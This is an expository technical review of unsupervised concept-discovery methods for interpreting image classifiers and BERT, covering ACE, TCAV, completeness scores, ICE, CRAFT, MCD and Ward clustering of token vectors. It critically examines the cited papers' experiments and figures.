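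The second experiment tested whether the network needs the concepts to be arranged correctly. For each class, Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 images by placing segments from the most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. In the revised paper, the network correctly classified more than 80% of the images for 20 of the 100 classes. In the first version, the average accuracy over all classes was 39.6%, although the authors had picked the number of concepts that gave the best result for each class. Images made from the least important concepts were classified correctly about 1% of the time.

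Both versions of the paper give the rate expected by chance as 0.001%. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, so the published figure is probably the fraction 0.001 with a percent sign added by mistake. The error hardly affects the conclusion, because 39.6% is still about 400 times the correct rate.

In the first version, results exceeded 80% for zebras, leopards and drilling platforms but were close to zero for police vans, bullet trains and jinrikishas (two-wheeled passenger carts pulled by a person). The network classifies a pile of zebra-skin patches as a zebra even though they don't form an animal, but it rarely identifies a bullet train from its pieces. Ghorbani and colleagues infer that classes like the bullet train depend on the object's overall structure. That seems likely, though cutting and stitching could also have destroyed something smaller, such as the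 train's long edges. Successes are easier to interpret because the network classified the images correctly from those segments alone.

### Jerseys and basketballs

In the paper's best-known example, the class "basketball", the players' jerseys had a higher TCAV score than the ball, which one would expect to be the most important concept. In the first version of the paper, the wooden floor was also more important than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them. The training task didn't require the network to single out the ball, since jerseys predicted the label nearly as well.

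Two results support the claim that the network uses jerseys. The derivative was positive for a large share of basketball photographs, and the network classified images stitched from jersey segments as basketball. The count of 48 out of 50 explains how the network could have learned to use jerseys, but is not further evidence that it did.

The comparison with the ball is weaker. A TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the prediction across photographs, so the jerseys' higher score doesn't mean that they raise it by more. The ball was also at a disadvantage in the clustering because, according to the appendix, there is usually only one per picture, whereas a photograph with several players can supply many jersey segments. A researcher could test the network's response to each separately by showing it a basketball in an empty gym and a group of players in jerseys without a ball.

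ACE found similar dependence on backgrounds and accessories in other classes. The reef behind a lionfish was important for predicting "lionfish", and the lights on a carousel mattered more than the horses. In other cases the network's ranking looked sensible. For police vans, the lettering was important and the asphalt under the van was not. Adding TCAV makes it possible to investigate whether the network uses a cluster in its predictions, which Wang and colleagues had left open for their clusters of railway tracks and sky.

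ACE's rankings may be misleading, as in the example of the European gallinule, a water bird. The grass in the background had a TCAV score of 0.73, while parts of the bird had 0.46, close to the 0.5 that indicates no consistent effect. Ghorbani and colleagues first took this to mean that the classifier might not recognise the bird reliably, and suggested training it on more varied backgrounds. Later in the paper, they say ACE might have done better with a segment containing the entire bird. If so, the low score may come from how SLIC divided the photographs, and the network may rely on the bird more than the ranking suggests.

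### Weaknesses the authors concede

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge such problems. SLIC divides images along changes in colour, which do not always follow object boundaries, so a segment may contain half an object or parts of two. The researchers suggest adjusting the number of segments to the class, since a nature scene may contain fewer concepts than a street. ACE also distorts good segments when it enlarges them and fills in their surroundings. Grobrugge (2025), in *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery*, credits ACE with understandable concepts but also notes that its segments require filling in and resizing.

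The measure of similarity is another source of error. ACE treats two segments as alike if their activations lie close together at "mixed_8", but those segments may not look alike to a person. Segments that do look alike can also end up in different clusters. ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three differently or k-means split a single group because it had to produce 25 clusters.

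Some clusters made no sense to people, though Ghorbani and colleagues describe these as rare and say that none was among the five most important concepts of any of the 100 classes. These clusters may rank low because of how TCAV scores them. A cluster of unrelated segments doesn't give the linear classifier a clear direction to learn, so its vector will vary with the random pictures and its average score will tend to stay near 0.5. TCAV would then rank such clusters low even if the network used some of the things in them.

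Incoherent clusters also seem to be more common in some classes than in others. In an example by Huang and colleagues, many of the concepts that ACE found for the class "tiger cat" were random or incomprehensible patches, partly because some photographs of tigers in ImageNet were labelled as tiger cats. ACE still pointed to these mislabelled photographs, because the concept that counted most strongly against "tiger cat" was a pattern of tiger stripes.

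This kind of inspection needs a person. One NeurIPS reviewer objected to the paper's suggestion that ACE could remove that need, writing that segmentation algorithms can produce garbage and that nobody can use bad concepts to debug a network. The reviewer would have preferred the paper to present ACE as an aid to human experts.

ACE is also limited to concepts that a segment of an image can show, and Ghorbani and colleagues concede that it may miss more complex or abstract ones. For example, a spatial relation, such as a rider sitting on a horse, would be hard to capture with separate segments of the rider and the horse. Ghorbani and colleagues expected the general idea to work for text as well but did not try it, and text has no direct counterpart to the segmentation step.

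## From image segments to factorised activations, 2020–2023

After ACE, several groups kept its general plan of finding concepts without labels and then scoring them, but replaced most of the method's parts. They objected that ACE's cut-out segments are unlike real photographs, and that a list of high-scoring clusters may leave much of the prediction unexplained. They also wanted to let one image region contain several concepts, and to turn concepts back into activations so they could measure what the clustering had lost. Most gave up k-means, though one group kept clustering and described each cluster by a subspace instead of a centroid.

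### Segments unlike the training images

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, object that ACE's enlarged, grey-padded segments are artificial inputs, and that resizing them discards information about scale and may distort their proportions. The segmentation also does not depend on the network, so its boundaries may cut across something the network treats as a unit.

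One solution is to run whole photographs through the network and use the vectors it computes at each grid position, as Wang and colleagues did in 2015. These vectors are activations the network actually produces, but in a deep layer each one depends on a large part of the image. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of VGG-16, where a vector in the last 7 × 7 grid depends on a square 164 pixels wide from an image 224 pixels wide. The square covers just over half of the image's area, so a vector at the position of a wheel may represent much more than the wheel.

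*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead cuts random rectangles out of the photographs and enlarges them to full size. Modern classifiers usually train on crops like these, and a rectangle needs no grey filler. A crop rarely isolates one thing, since a rectangle around a wheel also contains some road and bodywork, but this matters less if a method can find several concepts in one crop.

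There is little direct evidence on how much harm the segments did. Yeh and colleagues ran ACE on artificial images of simple shapes, once with segments and once with square patches. People shown the results identified an average of 2.75 of the five relevant shapes with segments and 3.0 with patches. The segments don't seem to have been ACE's main problem in this test, but only eight people judged each version, and drawn shapes are much simpler than photographs.

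### Whether the concepts account for the prediction

Ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to explain a prediction. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes m independent coin flips and outputs 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. Somebody who knows all but one of the flips can only guess the output. TCAV would also fail to identify the individual flips as important. Changing one from tails to heads raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half, so each flip would score around 0.5 and a researcher would discard it.

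Yeh and colleagues therefore measure a whole set of concepts at once. They call the measure *completeness* and compute it as follows:

1. Represent each concept by a vector of length one in activation space.
2. For each patch of an image x, take the dot product of its activation with every concept vector, and set values below a threshold to zero. After rescaling, these numbers form the concept scores, s(x).
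3. Train a small network, r, to turn the concept scores back into activations, and pass these to g, the unchanged remainder of the original network.
4. Compare the resulting accuracy with the accuracy of the original network.

If y is the correct label and a is the accuracy of random guessing, then

completeness = (max over r of P[g(r(s(x))) predicts y] − a) / (P[g(h(x)) predicts y] − a).

For example, with 50 equally common classes, guessing is right 2% of the time. If the original network is right 90% of the time and predictions from the concept scores can be right 70% of the time, completeness is 68/88, or about 77%. In the coin-flip example, completeness is 1 for the full set of flips and 0 if any flip is missing.

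Keeping g unchanged ties the measure to the original network, because r only supplies activations and g must still classify them. But r is fairly flexible (two layers with 500 hidden units), and its training rewards any output that leads g to the right label. With enough arbitrary directions, r could reconstruct the activations and the completeness score would be near 1. A high score is therefore meaningful only when the concepts are few and people can understand them. Even then, it doesn't prove that the original network uses those concepts to classify.

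Yeh and colleagues learn concept vectors by gradient descent instead of clustering activations. They adjust the vectors to increase completeness, with a term that draws each vector towards its nearest patches and pushes different vectors apart. They then divide the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each concept with its average contribution when it is added to sets of the others.

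They tested the method on the images of shapes mentioned above. Each image could contain 15 kinds of shape, but only five determined the labels. People looked at the patches nearest to each of five discovered concepts and named the shape the patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, 3.75 with k-means on patches, and 3.9 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

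The comparison favours the new method because it trains on the labels, while k-means and PCA do not use them, so nothing steered the clustering towards these five shapes rather than the other ten. ACE did use the network's predictions, through TCAV, but it did worse than plain k-means and sometimes picked several clusters for the same shape. Many of the labels depended on combinations of shapes, which a TCAV ranking may miss.

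Yeh and colleagues applied their method to photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Unlike ACE, it looked for concepts in all the classes at once. One concept it found, grass, mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. In their graphs, the method's concepts were also more complete than those from the other methods on this dataset.

Yeh and colleagues extended the approach to text in the same paper, replacing image patches with runs of ten consecutive words. They studied a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and found four concepts that together had a completeness of 0.97. Two consisted mostly of negative phrases ("wasting my time with a comment") and two mostly of positive ones. This makes the high score less surprising, because with only two classes, a single direction from negative to positive might score nearly as high.

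Yeh and colleagues also added phrases from each concept to the end of the test reviews. The average prediction (higher is more positive) fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with phrases from one negative concept and rose to 0.678 with phrases from one positive concept. These phrases clearly affect the network's predictions, but "awful" would probably affect them whichever method had found the word.

### Turning concepts back into activations

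ACE discards many segments and replaces the rest with cluster labels, but it provides no way to measure how much of the network's behaviour is lost. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE to measure this loss. ICE takes the vectors at every grid position in photographs of one class, stacks them as the rows of A, and finds codes Z and a dictionary D such that A ≈ Z D^T. It then passes the rebuilt activations, Z D^T, through the rest of the network and compares the predictions with the original ones.

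K-means can do the same by replacing each vector with its centroid. Zhang and colleagues preferred *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF), which minimises the same squared error but requires every number in Z and D to be zero or positive. This constraint suits many image classifiers because they set negative activations to zero.

In the rectangle example, the dictionary with the atoms (10,0) and (0,2) was already a non-negative factorisation. The atoms (10,2) and (0,2) could also rebuild all four corners, but only with subtraction, since (10,0) is (10,2) minus (0,2). NMF only lets atoms add to each other, which favours atoms that represent parts of a whole, such as an animal's eyes and ears.

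An NMF code can have several non-zero weights of any positive size. The point (5,2) gets the code (0.5, 1), which is half of the "right" atom plus all of the "high" one. K-means with the centroids (0,1) and (10,1) would have to assign this point arbitrarily, because it is equally far from both. Zhang and colleagues point out that k-means may also split weak and strong instances of one concept into separate clusters, since they lie far apart even though they point in the same direction. NMF can represent both with one atom at different weights.

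Like k-means, the usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the best codes for a fixed dictionary, then the best dictionary for those codes. Each step is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, but the alternation as a whole can still settle on a poor solution. Several factorisations may also fit equally well. For a new image, one keeps the dictionary and computes only the codes.

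Zhang and colleagues recommend applying ICE to the last grid of activations, just before the network averages over the positions and applies a linear layer. A concept's effect on the class score is then its average weight in the image multiplied by a constant. This lets ICE split a single photograph's score into contributions from each concept and from whatever the factorisation left out, whereas ACE only ranks concepts for a class as a whole.

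To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the activations of ResNet50, another image classifier, with 5 to 50 atoms per class. They used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, followed closely by NMF. K-means was worst, as expected given its one-hot codes. With at least 30 atoms, replacing the activations with their PCA or NMF versions reduced accuracy by 2–5%.

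They also tested whether 157 participants could understand the concepts. Each question showed a photograph with one concept highlighted and five sets of example images, and participants had to pick the matching set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 20%.

| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
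| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF scored higher than k-means every time, but the difference was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Each of the nine participant groups had only about 17 people. When participants described the concepts in a word or two, their descriptions agreed about as well for k-means as for NMF. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that NMF concepts are "at least equally interpretable". *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) overstates the result by reporting that it shows ICE is more interpretable than ACE. Zhang and colleagues used k-means on grid vectors, which they assumed to be similar to ACE, but did not test ACE itself.

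PCA's reconstructions preserved predictions best, but PCA was the worst at helping people recognise concepts. K-means' results were almost the opposite, and its main weakness was losing information.

### Several concepts in one region

ACE allowed only one concept per region. ICE removed this limit for individual grid positions, and CRAFT later removed it for crops. In CRAFT, NMF can give a crop of a lettered jersey weights on two atoms, one for jerseys and one for lettering.

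Fel, Picard and colleagues claim a further advantage over ICE, which they say treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This criticism doesn't seem to fit ICE as Zhang and colleagues describe it, because ICE makes every position a separate row of A and does not record where the row came from. CRAFT removes the location more thoroughly by averaging the activations over all positions in a crop.

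CRAFT also differs from ACE in using the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, rather than images whose correct label is that class. This helps to explain mistakes. For example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", and CRAFT traced the error to dirt and ski trousers, two concepts common in photographs of that class.

A late layer may combine several things into one concept because the network is bringing together all the images of a class. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest weights on its atom and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues tested this step by showing people five crops, one of which came from a different concept of the same class. People with machine-learning expertise found the odd one out 70% of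 the time for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other participants' scores rose from 61% to 67%, which was barely statistically significant.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and records the class score, Y. The importance of concept i, its *total Sobol index*, is

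S_i = E[Var(Y | all the other random numbers)] / Var(Y).

This is the share of the variation in the class score that would remain, on average, if every concept except i were held fixed. Unlike TCAV, it accounts for large changes and interactions between concepts, so it should detect concepts that matter only in combination, as in the coin-flip example. When Fel, Picard and colleagues removed concepts from the code in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's.

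CRAFT and ACE were compared on how well their explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied images together with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images. A utility of 1 means they did as well as people given no explanation. The tasks were to tell huskies from wolves (where the network had learned a bias), to classify leaves, and to tell two species of fox apart.

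| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with concepts located in each image | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best heatmap without concepts | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On huskies and wolves, people who used CRAFT predicted the network's output correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 71% for ACE and 62% without an explanation. On leaves, CRAFT's advantage was small, and a simple heatmap did almost as well. None of the explanations helped with foxes, and people with either ACE or CRAFT did worse than people without one.

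CRAFT beat ACE on all three tasks even when it showed only concepts, which is better evidence than ICE's study provides. But besides their codes, the two methods differ in their image regions, how they choose photographs and how they score importance, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from allowing several concepts per region.

### Clusters as subspaces

Vielhaben and colleagues kept the clustering step but dropped the centroids. They argue that a network may represent a concept by a range of related directions, and they define a concept as a *subspace*, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Their method, MCD, finds these subspaces with *sparse subspace clustering*:

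1. Collect grid vectors from a set of photographs.
2. Express each vector as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible.
3. Link vectors that help to rebuild each other, and divide the resulting network of links into clusters.
4. Run PCA on each cluster to find a small set of directions that spans it.

Step 2 works because a vector in a plane is easiest to rebuild from other vectors in the same plane, even if they aren't close together. For example, (2,0) and (10,0) lie on the same line through the origin, so each is a multiple of the other, and the method can group them even though k-means might not.

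MCD assigns each vector used to find the concepts to one cluster, but it can describe a new vector as a sum of parts, one from each subspace, plus a remainder outside them all. It therefore combines clustering with the kind of composition that NMF allows.

If a linear layer follows, the class score is the dot product of the averaged activation with a weight vector w, plus a constant. The parts of the activation contribute separately to this product, and their contributions add up exactly. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation, but it would hold for any set of independent subspaces, even random ones, because the remainder counts as a part. A more informative number is

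η = 1 − |w_⊥|² / |w|²,

where w_⊥ is the component of w perpendicular to all the concepts. This is the share of the weight vector's squared length that the concepts cover. Yeh and colleagues' measure requires training an extra network, whereas this one needs only the concepts and the weights.

In the rectangle example, a network that passes on only the second coordinate has w = (0,1). If the only concept is the "right" direction, (1,0), then η is 0, even though the left and right clusters explain 96% of the variance. If the only concept is "high", η is 1. So when only linear operations follow the chosen layer, η reveals clusters that describe the activations well but don't affect the output.

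Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD on ten ImageNet classes by removing concepts from photographs, starting with the most relevant, and filling the gaps to match their surroundings. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, which avoided the advantage that large concepts could have in ACE's own test. Accuracy fell faster with MCD than with ACE or with a version of MCD that used k-means for clustering. The comparison with the k-means version is cleaner because only the clustering algorithm changed. ACE was at some disadvantage because it has no importance scores for individual images, so the researchers had to remove concepts in the same order for every image in a class.

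A method could make accuracy decline quickly by treating the whole object as a single concept, so a fast decline is not enough by itself. PCA came close to this. Removing its first concept reduced accuracy, but removing more made little difference.

### One problem under different constraints

By 2023, researchers had several ways to extract concepts, and evaluations tended to differ from paper to paper. Fel, Boutin and colleagues treated all these methods as the same factorisation problem under different constraints. K-means requires one-hot codes, NMF requires non-negative numbers, PCA requires perpendicular atoms of length one, and sparse autoencoders limit the number of non-zero weights in each code.

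They then compared k-means, PCA and NMF on the next-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. They measured five properties:

- *Reconstruction error* is the size of the difference between the original and rebuilt activations, relative to the originals.
- *Sparsity* is the share of zeros in the codes. (The text defines it as the share of non-zero weights, but the published numbers fit only the opposite definition.)
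- *Instability* measures how much the atoms change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.
- *Distribution error* measures how far the rebuilt activations, taken together, are from the distribution of the originals.
- *Implausibility* measures how far each rebuilt activation is from the nearest real ones.

Each cell gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. Lower is better except for sparsity.

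| Measure | k-means | NMF | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 |
| Sparsity | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Instability | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 |
| Distribution error | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 |
| Implausibility | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 |

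K-means had the largest reconstruction error on every network, but the gap was modest. PCA gives the lowest error possible with a given number of atoms, and its error on ResNet50 was still 0.54, compared with 0.66 for k-means. Most of the error therefore came from using so few atoms (the k-means sparsity of 0.95 implies 20 atoms) rather than from restricting each activation to one of them. NMF closed about three-quarters of the gap between k-means and PCA.

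K-means scored best on sparsity, which its one-hot codes guarantee, and was by far the most stable method. The stability measure may somewhat overstate its advantage, because it compares the directions of atoms. If the centroids of one class all point roughly towards the class average, even mismatched centroids would look similar, whereas PCA's perpendicular atoms would not. Still, a researcher who wants to find the same concepts again in new data has some reason to prefer k-means.

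The activations rebuilt by k-means were also as plausible as those from NMF on two networks and more plausible on the third. A centroid need not lie near any real activation, but in these layers it apparently lay close enough. However, k-means had a clearly higher distribution error than the other methods on MobileNetV2, probably because it replaces thousands of different activations with 20 points.

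Fel, Boutin and colleagues judged NMF the best compromise and used it in the rest of their work. That judgement depends on how much one values reconstruction and composition relative to stability, and none of the five numbers measures whether people understand the concepts. They also put the sparse autoencoder into their formula and illustrated the concepts it found for "rabbit", but left it out of the measurements.

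## Clustering BERT's token vectors, 2019–2022

ACE had to cut photographs into segments, but a language model already computes a separate vector for every token. Most of the early work on clustering these vectors used BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google trained it to predict missing words in a text, so a token's vector can depend on the words both before and after it. The common version, BERT-base, has 12 layers, each of which produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token. An embedding layer comes before these 12, and its vectors reflect the token and its position but not the surrounding words.

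### Senses, text types and topics

Words with several meanings offer a simple way to test whether BERT's vectors reflect context. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and plotted the word's vectors in two dimensions. For "die", the vectors formed separate groups for the verb, the German article and the singular of "dice".

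They then used a corpus with hand-labelled word senses, computed the centroid of each sense's vectors, and assigned new occurrences to the nearest centroid. This scored 71.1 on F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100), compared with 64.8 for always guessing a word's most common sense. The score rose steadily from earlier to later layers. Because the centroids came from labelled examples, the result shows that vectors for different senses lie in different places, but not that a clustering algorithm would find the senses without labels.

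Coenen and colleagues also took pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses and joined each pair with "and". This raised the share of last-layer vectors closer to the wrong sense's centroid from 2.4% to 8.2%. A token's vector therefore picks up some of its meaning from neighbouring text, even when that text is irrelevant.

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, clustered whole sentences, representing each one by the average of its tokens' last-layer vectors. They took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, the Koran and software manuals. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which resembles k-means but gives each point a probability of belonging to each cluster. To score the result, they labelled each cluster with its most common source and measured *purity*,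 the share of sentences whose source matched their cluster's label. Purity was 87.7% for BERT-base with five clusters.

Vocabulary alone would separate the Koran from a software manual to some extent. But BERT's purity was much higher than the 53.7% for averaged vectors from word2vec, an older model that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which finds topics from the words that occur together in documents, scored 24.3%, but it had only these 10,000 sentences to learn from. The paper's figure for random assignment, 15.1%, can't be right under this definition, because the most common of five sources always makes up at least a fifth of a cluster.

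Some of the "errors" are understandable. The subtitle "I am Spa'am, high priest of the boars" ended up in the Koran cluster. More than half of the sentences wrongly assigned to the software cluster contained numbers, which occur in all kinds of text. Aharoni and Goldberg took the understandable errors as a sign that a sentence's source is too crude a label for its type.

In *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, Thompson and Mimno (2020) ran k-means on the vectors of individual tokens from 1,000 Wikipedia articles, after removing very common and very rare words and comparing vectors by direction only. When they made 500 clusters from BERT's vectors, the clusters looked much like LDA's topics but were grammatically more uniform. They measured this by the entropy of the parts of speech among the 20 top words in each cluster or topic, which is zero if all 20 are the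 same part of speech. The median was 0.86 for BERT and 1.11 for LDA. BERT's clusters also separated the verb "land", grouped with "arrived", from the noun "land", grouped with "acres".

The same procedure worked badly on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that does better on most language tests. One of its clusters contained only "game", "games" and "Game". Evidently a model can perform well even if k-means doesn't sort its vectors into sensible groups. The last layer of GPT-2, another language model, also gave poor clusters, probably because nearly all its vectors point in a similar direction. The two layers before it gave usable ones.

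### From five million words to 1,000 clusters

These studies showed that BERT's vectors reflect distinctions people already had in mind. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to list the distinctions that the vectors reflect. They started with 250,000 sentences from 2018 news articles, about five million tokens. Ward's method needs too much memory for that many vectors, so they cut the sample to about 210,000 tokens by removing words that occurred only once, closed-class words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") and, in their description, tokens "with a frequency higher than 10".

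It isn't clear what the last rule means. Taken literally, it leaves only words that occurred between two and ten times. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by largely the same team on the same news collection, instead dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times and kept at most ten occurrences of each remaining word. That filter removes the rare words that the literal reading would keep. The published clusters don't show which filter Dalvi and colleagues used. Words like "catfish" and "octopus" would fit the literal reading, but another cluster contains months of the year, which are common in the news.

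Either way, even a common word contributes at most ten vectors, so the clusters reflect a sample of BERT's vocabulary more than the text it usually processes. They also can't show how BERT groups words such as "not" and "because", which the filter removed.

Dalvi and colleagues ran the sentences through BERT-base-cased, which distinguishes capital letters from lowercase ones, and saved the vectors from the embedding layer and all 12 layers after it. They clustered each layer separately with Ward's method and cut each resulting tree into 1,000 clusters, so the average cluster had about 210 tokens. In earlier trials, they had aimed to avoid many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words.

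### What the annotators found

Reading clusters is slow, so Dalvi and colleagues had people annotate only the last layer, and only a random 279 of its 1,000 clusters. Three annotators looked at each cluster's words and the sentences they came from, decided whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, gave it one or more labels from a list that grew as they worked. The labels form a hierarchy, so an ice-hockey cluster is "semantic: entertainment: sport: ice hockey". If the cluster had a sibling in Ward's tree, the annotators also judged whether the two would make a meaningful group.

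They found 243 of the 279 clusters meaningful, or 87.1%. They also approved 142 of the 187 combined pairs, or 75.9%. Agreement was fairly good by a measure called kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. On whether a cluster was meaningful, p_o averaged 0.917. But when nearly all the answers are "yes", people will often agree by chance, and p_e was about 0.79 here. That gives the reported kappa of 0.61.

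This figure probably overstates how well the annotators agreed with each other. Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator's answers with the final answers, which they had reached by resolving disagreements among the same three people, so each annotator had already influenced the final answers.

The 87.1% figure also has no baseline. A cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared almost anything, including a topic, a part of speech or a few letters. People would surely approve far fewer random groups of words, but clusters from the embedding layer would be a stricter baseline. That layer has no access to context, yet it might still produce many groups that people could name, such as words beginning with "anti". Without annotations of those clusters, we can't tell how much of the 87.1% depends on what BERT computes in its 12 later layers.

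Of the annotators' 174 different labels, 152 concerned meaning, 11 concerned spelling or other features of the written word, 10 concerned parts of speech and similar properties, and one concerned sentence structure. This is weaker evidence that BERT's last layer is organised by meaning than it looks, because the instructions told annotators to look for meaning first and syntax second. They would therefore tend to name a cluster of football players after football, even if the words most consistently shared a position in the sentence.

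### Percentages, seafood and housekeepers

The most convincing example is a pair of sibling clusters of decimal numbers. The numbers in one came from percentages, such as "9.6%", and those in the other from sums of money, such as "9.6 billion euros". The number looks the same in both cases, so the split must come from context. A part-of-speech tagger would tag them all as "cardinal number", so a study that tested BERT only for that tag would miss the difference.

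The animal clusters are less clear. Dalvi and colleagues report that BERT separated land, sea and flying animals. But their list of labels includes only land and sea animals, and QCRI, the Qatari institute where most of the team worked, shows birds under "land animal" on its page for the resulting dataset. The words they give for sea animals include "salmon", "trout", "crabs", "oysters" and "squid", so "seafood" would fit equally well as a label. A news corpus probably mentions these animals as food at least as often as it mentions them as wildlife, and we can't tell from the label whether BERT grouped them as sea animals or as food.

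Another cluster put "Moms", "Mothers", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT associates these jobs with women, even where the sentence doesn't indicate gender. One of the sentences praises welfare staff for "good housekeeping" after they found an error in disability benefits. The association is plausible, given how people have written about such jobs, but mothers, aunts and nannies also all look after a household, which might be why the words are together. It would help to know where BERT puts "Dads", "Grandpa" and "butler", because if they were in the same cluster, the gender explanation would be wrong.

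A similar cluster contained names that the annotators labelled as Muslim. It included "Musa" from a list of footballers booked in a match, where nothing else in the sentence indicated the player's background. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a system that decides on loans should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. The cluster shows that BERT's vectors contain this information, but finding out whether a loan system built on BERT would use it would require testing such a system.

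### Matching clusters with existing categories

Dalvi and colleagues used an automatic method to compare all 1,000 clusters in a layer. They tagged the words in their sample with categories from linguistics and psychology, such as "adverb", and counted a cluster as *aligned* with a category if at least 90% of its tokens had that tag. The table shows the results for the last layer. The percentages can't be added up because a cluster can align with categories of several types.

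| Type of category | Example | Aligned clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Plural noun | 29.7% |
| Casing | Word starting with a capital | 22.9% |
| Semantic tag | Geopolitical entity | 9.6% |
| CCG (detailed grammatical role) | Word that needs a noun phrase after it | 8.7% |
| Chunk (position in a phrase) | Start of a noun phrase | 6.3% |
| WordNet (a dictionary of related meanings) | Noun for a food | 3.9% |
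| First word of a sentence | – | 3.5% |
| Shared run of letters | "ome" | 2.0% |
| LIWC (psychological word lists) | Word about social life | 1.5% |
| Suffix | "-ful" | 0.5% |

The threshold is strict enough to rule out chance matches. Even if half the tokens in the sample were nouns, a random cluster of 200 tokens would practically never contain 180 nouns. But the threshold also excludes clusters that people would find coherent. A cluster split evenly between "oyster" and "oysters" fails because singular and plural nouns have different tags. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of aligned clusters rose from 30% to 50%.

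The method may be circular, because classifiers built on BERT produced the part-of-speech, semantic, CCG and chunk tags. A tagger's mistakes could therefore follow the same groupings as the clusters. But this would give BERT an advantage over other models, and in the paper's appendix RoBERTa and another model, XLNet, had substantially more matches than BERT with most of these categories. The circularity therefore doesn't seem to have had much effect.

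RoBERTa's result is also surprising because Thompson and Mimno had found its clusters so poor. They used k-means and judged the clusters as topics, whereas Dalvi and colleagues used Ward's method and looked for parts of speech. A cluster containing only "game" and "games" is useless as a topic but might do well as a set of nouns. So it means little to say that one model's vectors cluster better than another's without naming the algorithm and the test.

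Sajjad and colleagues applied the same rule to seven models and counted the clusters that aligned with any existing category. Averaged over layers, the share was 43.6% for XLNet, the lowest, 47.2% for the cased version of BERT, and 72.4% for XLM-R, a multilingual model and the highest. They suggest that training on many languages makes a model learn more linguistic properties, but much of XLM-R's total comes from spelling. Multilingual models split words into smaller pieces, and up to 48% of their clusters matched a shared run of letters. XLNet had a lower share than BERT but does better on a standard set of language tests, so a higher share does not always go with better performance.

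At the last layer, annotators understood most of the clusters they read, but fewer than a third of all clusters matched a part of speech. Dalvi and colleagues infer that BERT has learned "novel" concepts missing from the usual lists. That seems right for the decimals, but many other unmatched clusters were new only as combinations of known categories, such as several verb forms, or singular and plural names of foods and plants. Sajjad and colleagues could explain most of their unmatched clusters by combining three existing categories.

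### Changes from layer to layer

People had annotated only the last layer, so all comparisons between layers depend on the automatic matches. In the embedding layer, many clusters consisted of words that shared a run of letters, and such clusters became rarer in each later layer. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces and the researchers averaged the pieces' vectors, so words with a piece in common start out close together. Clusters based on a shared suffix were most common somewhat later, in the lower-middle layers, perhaps because a suffix such as "-ful" also carries grammatical information.

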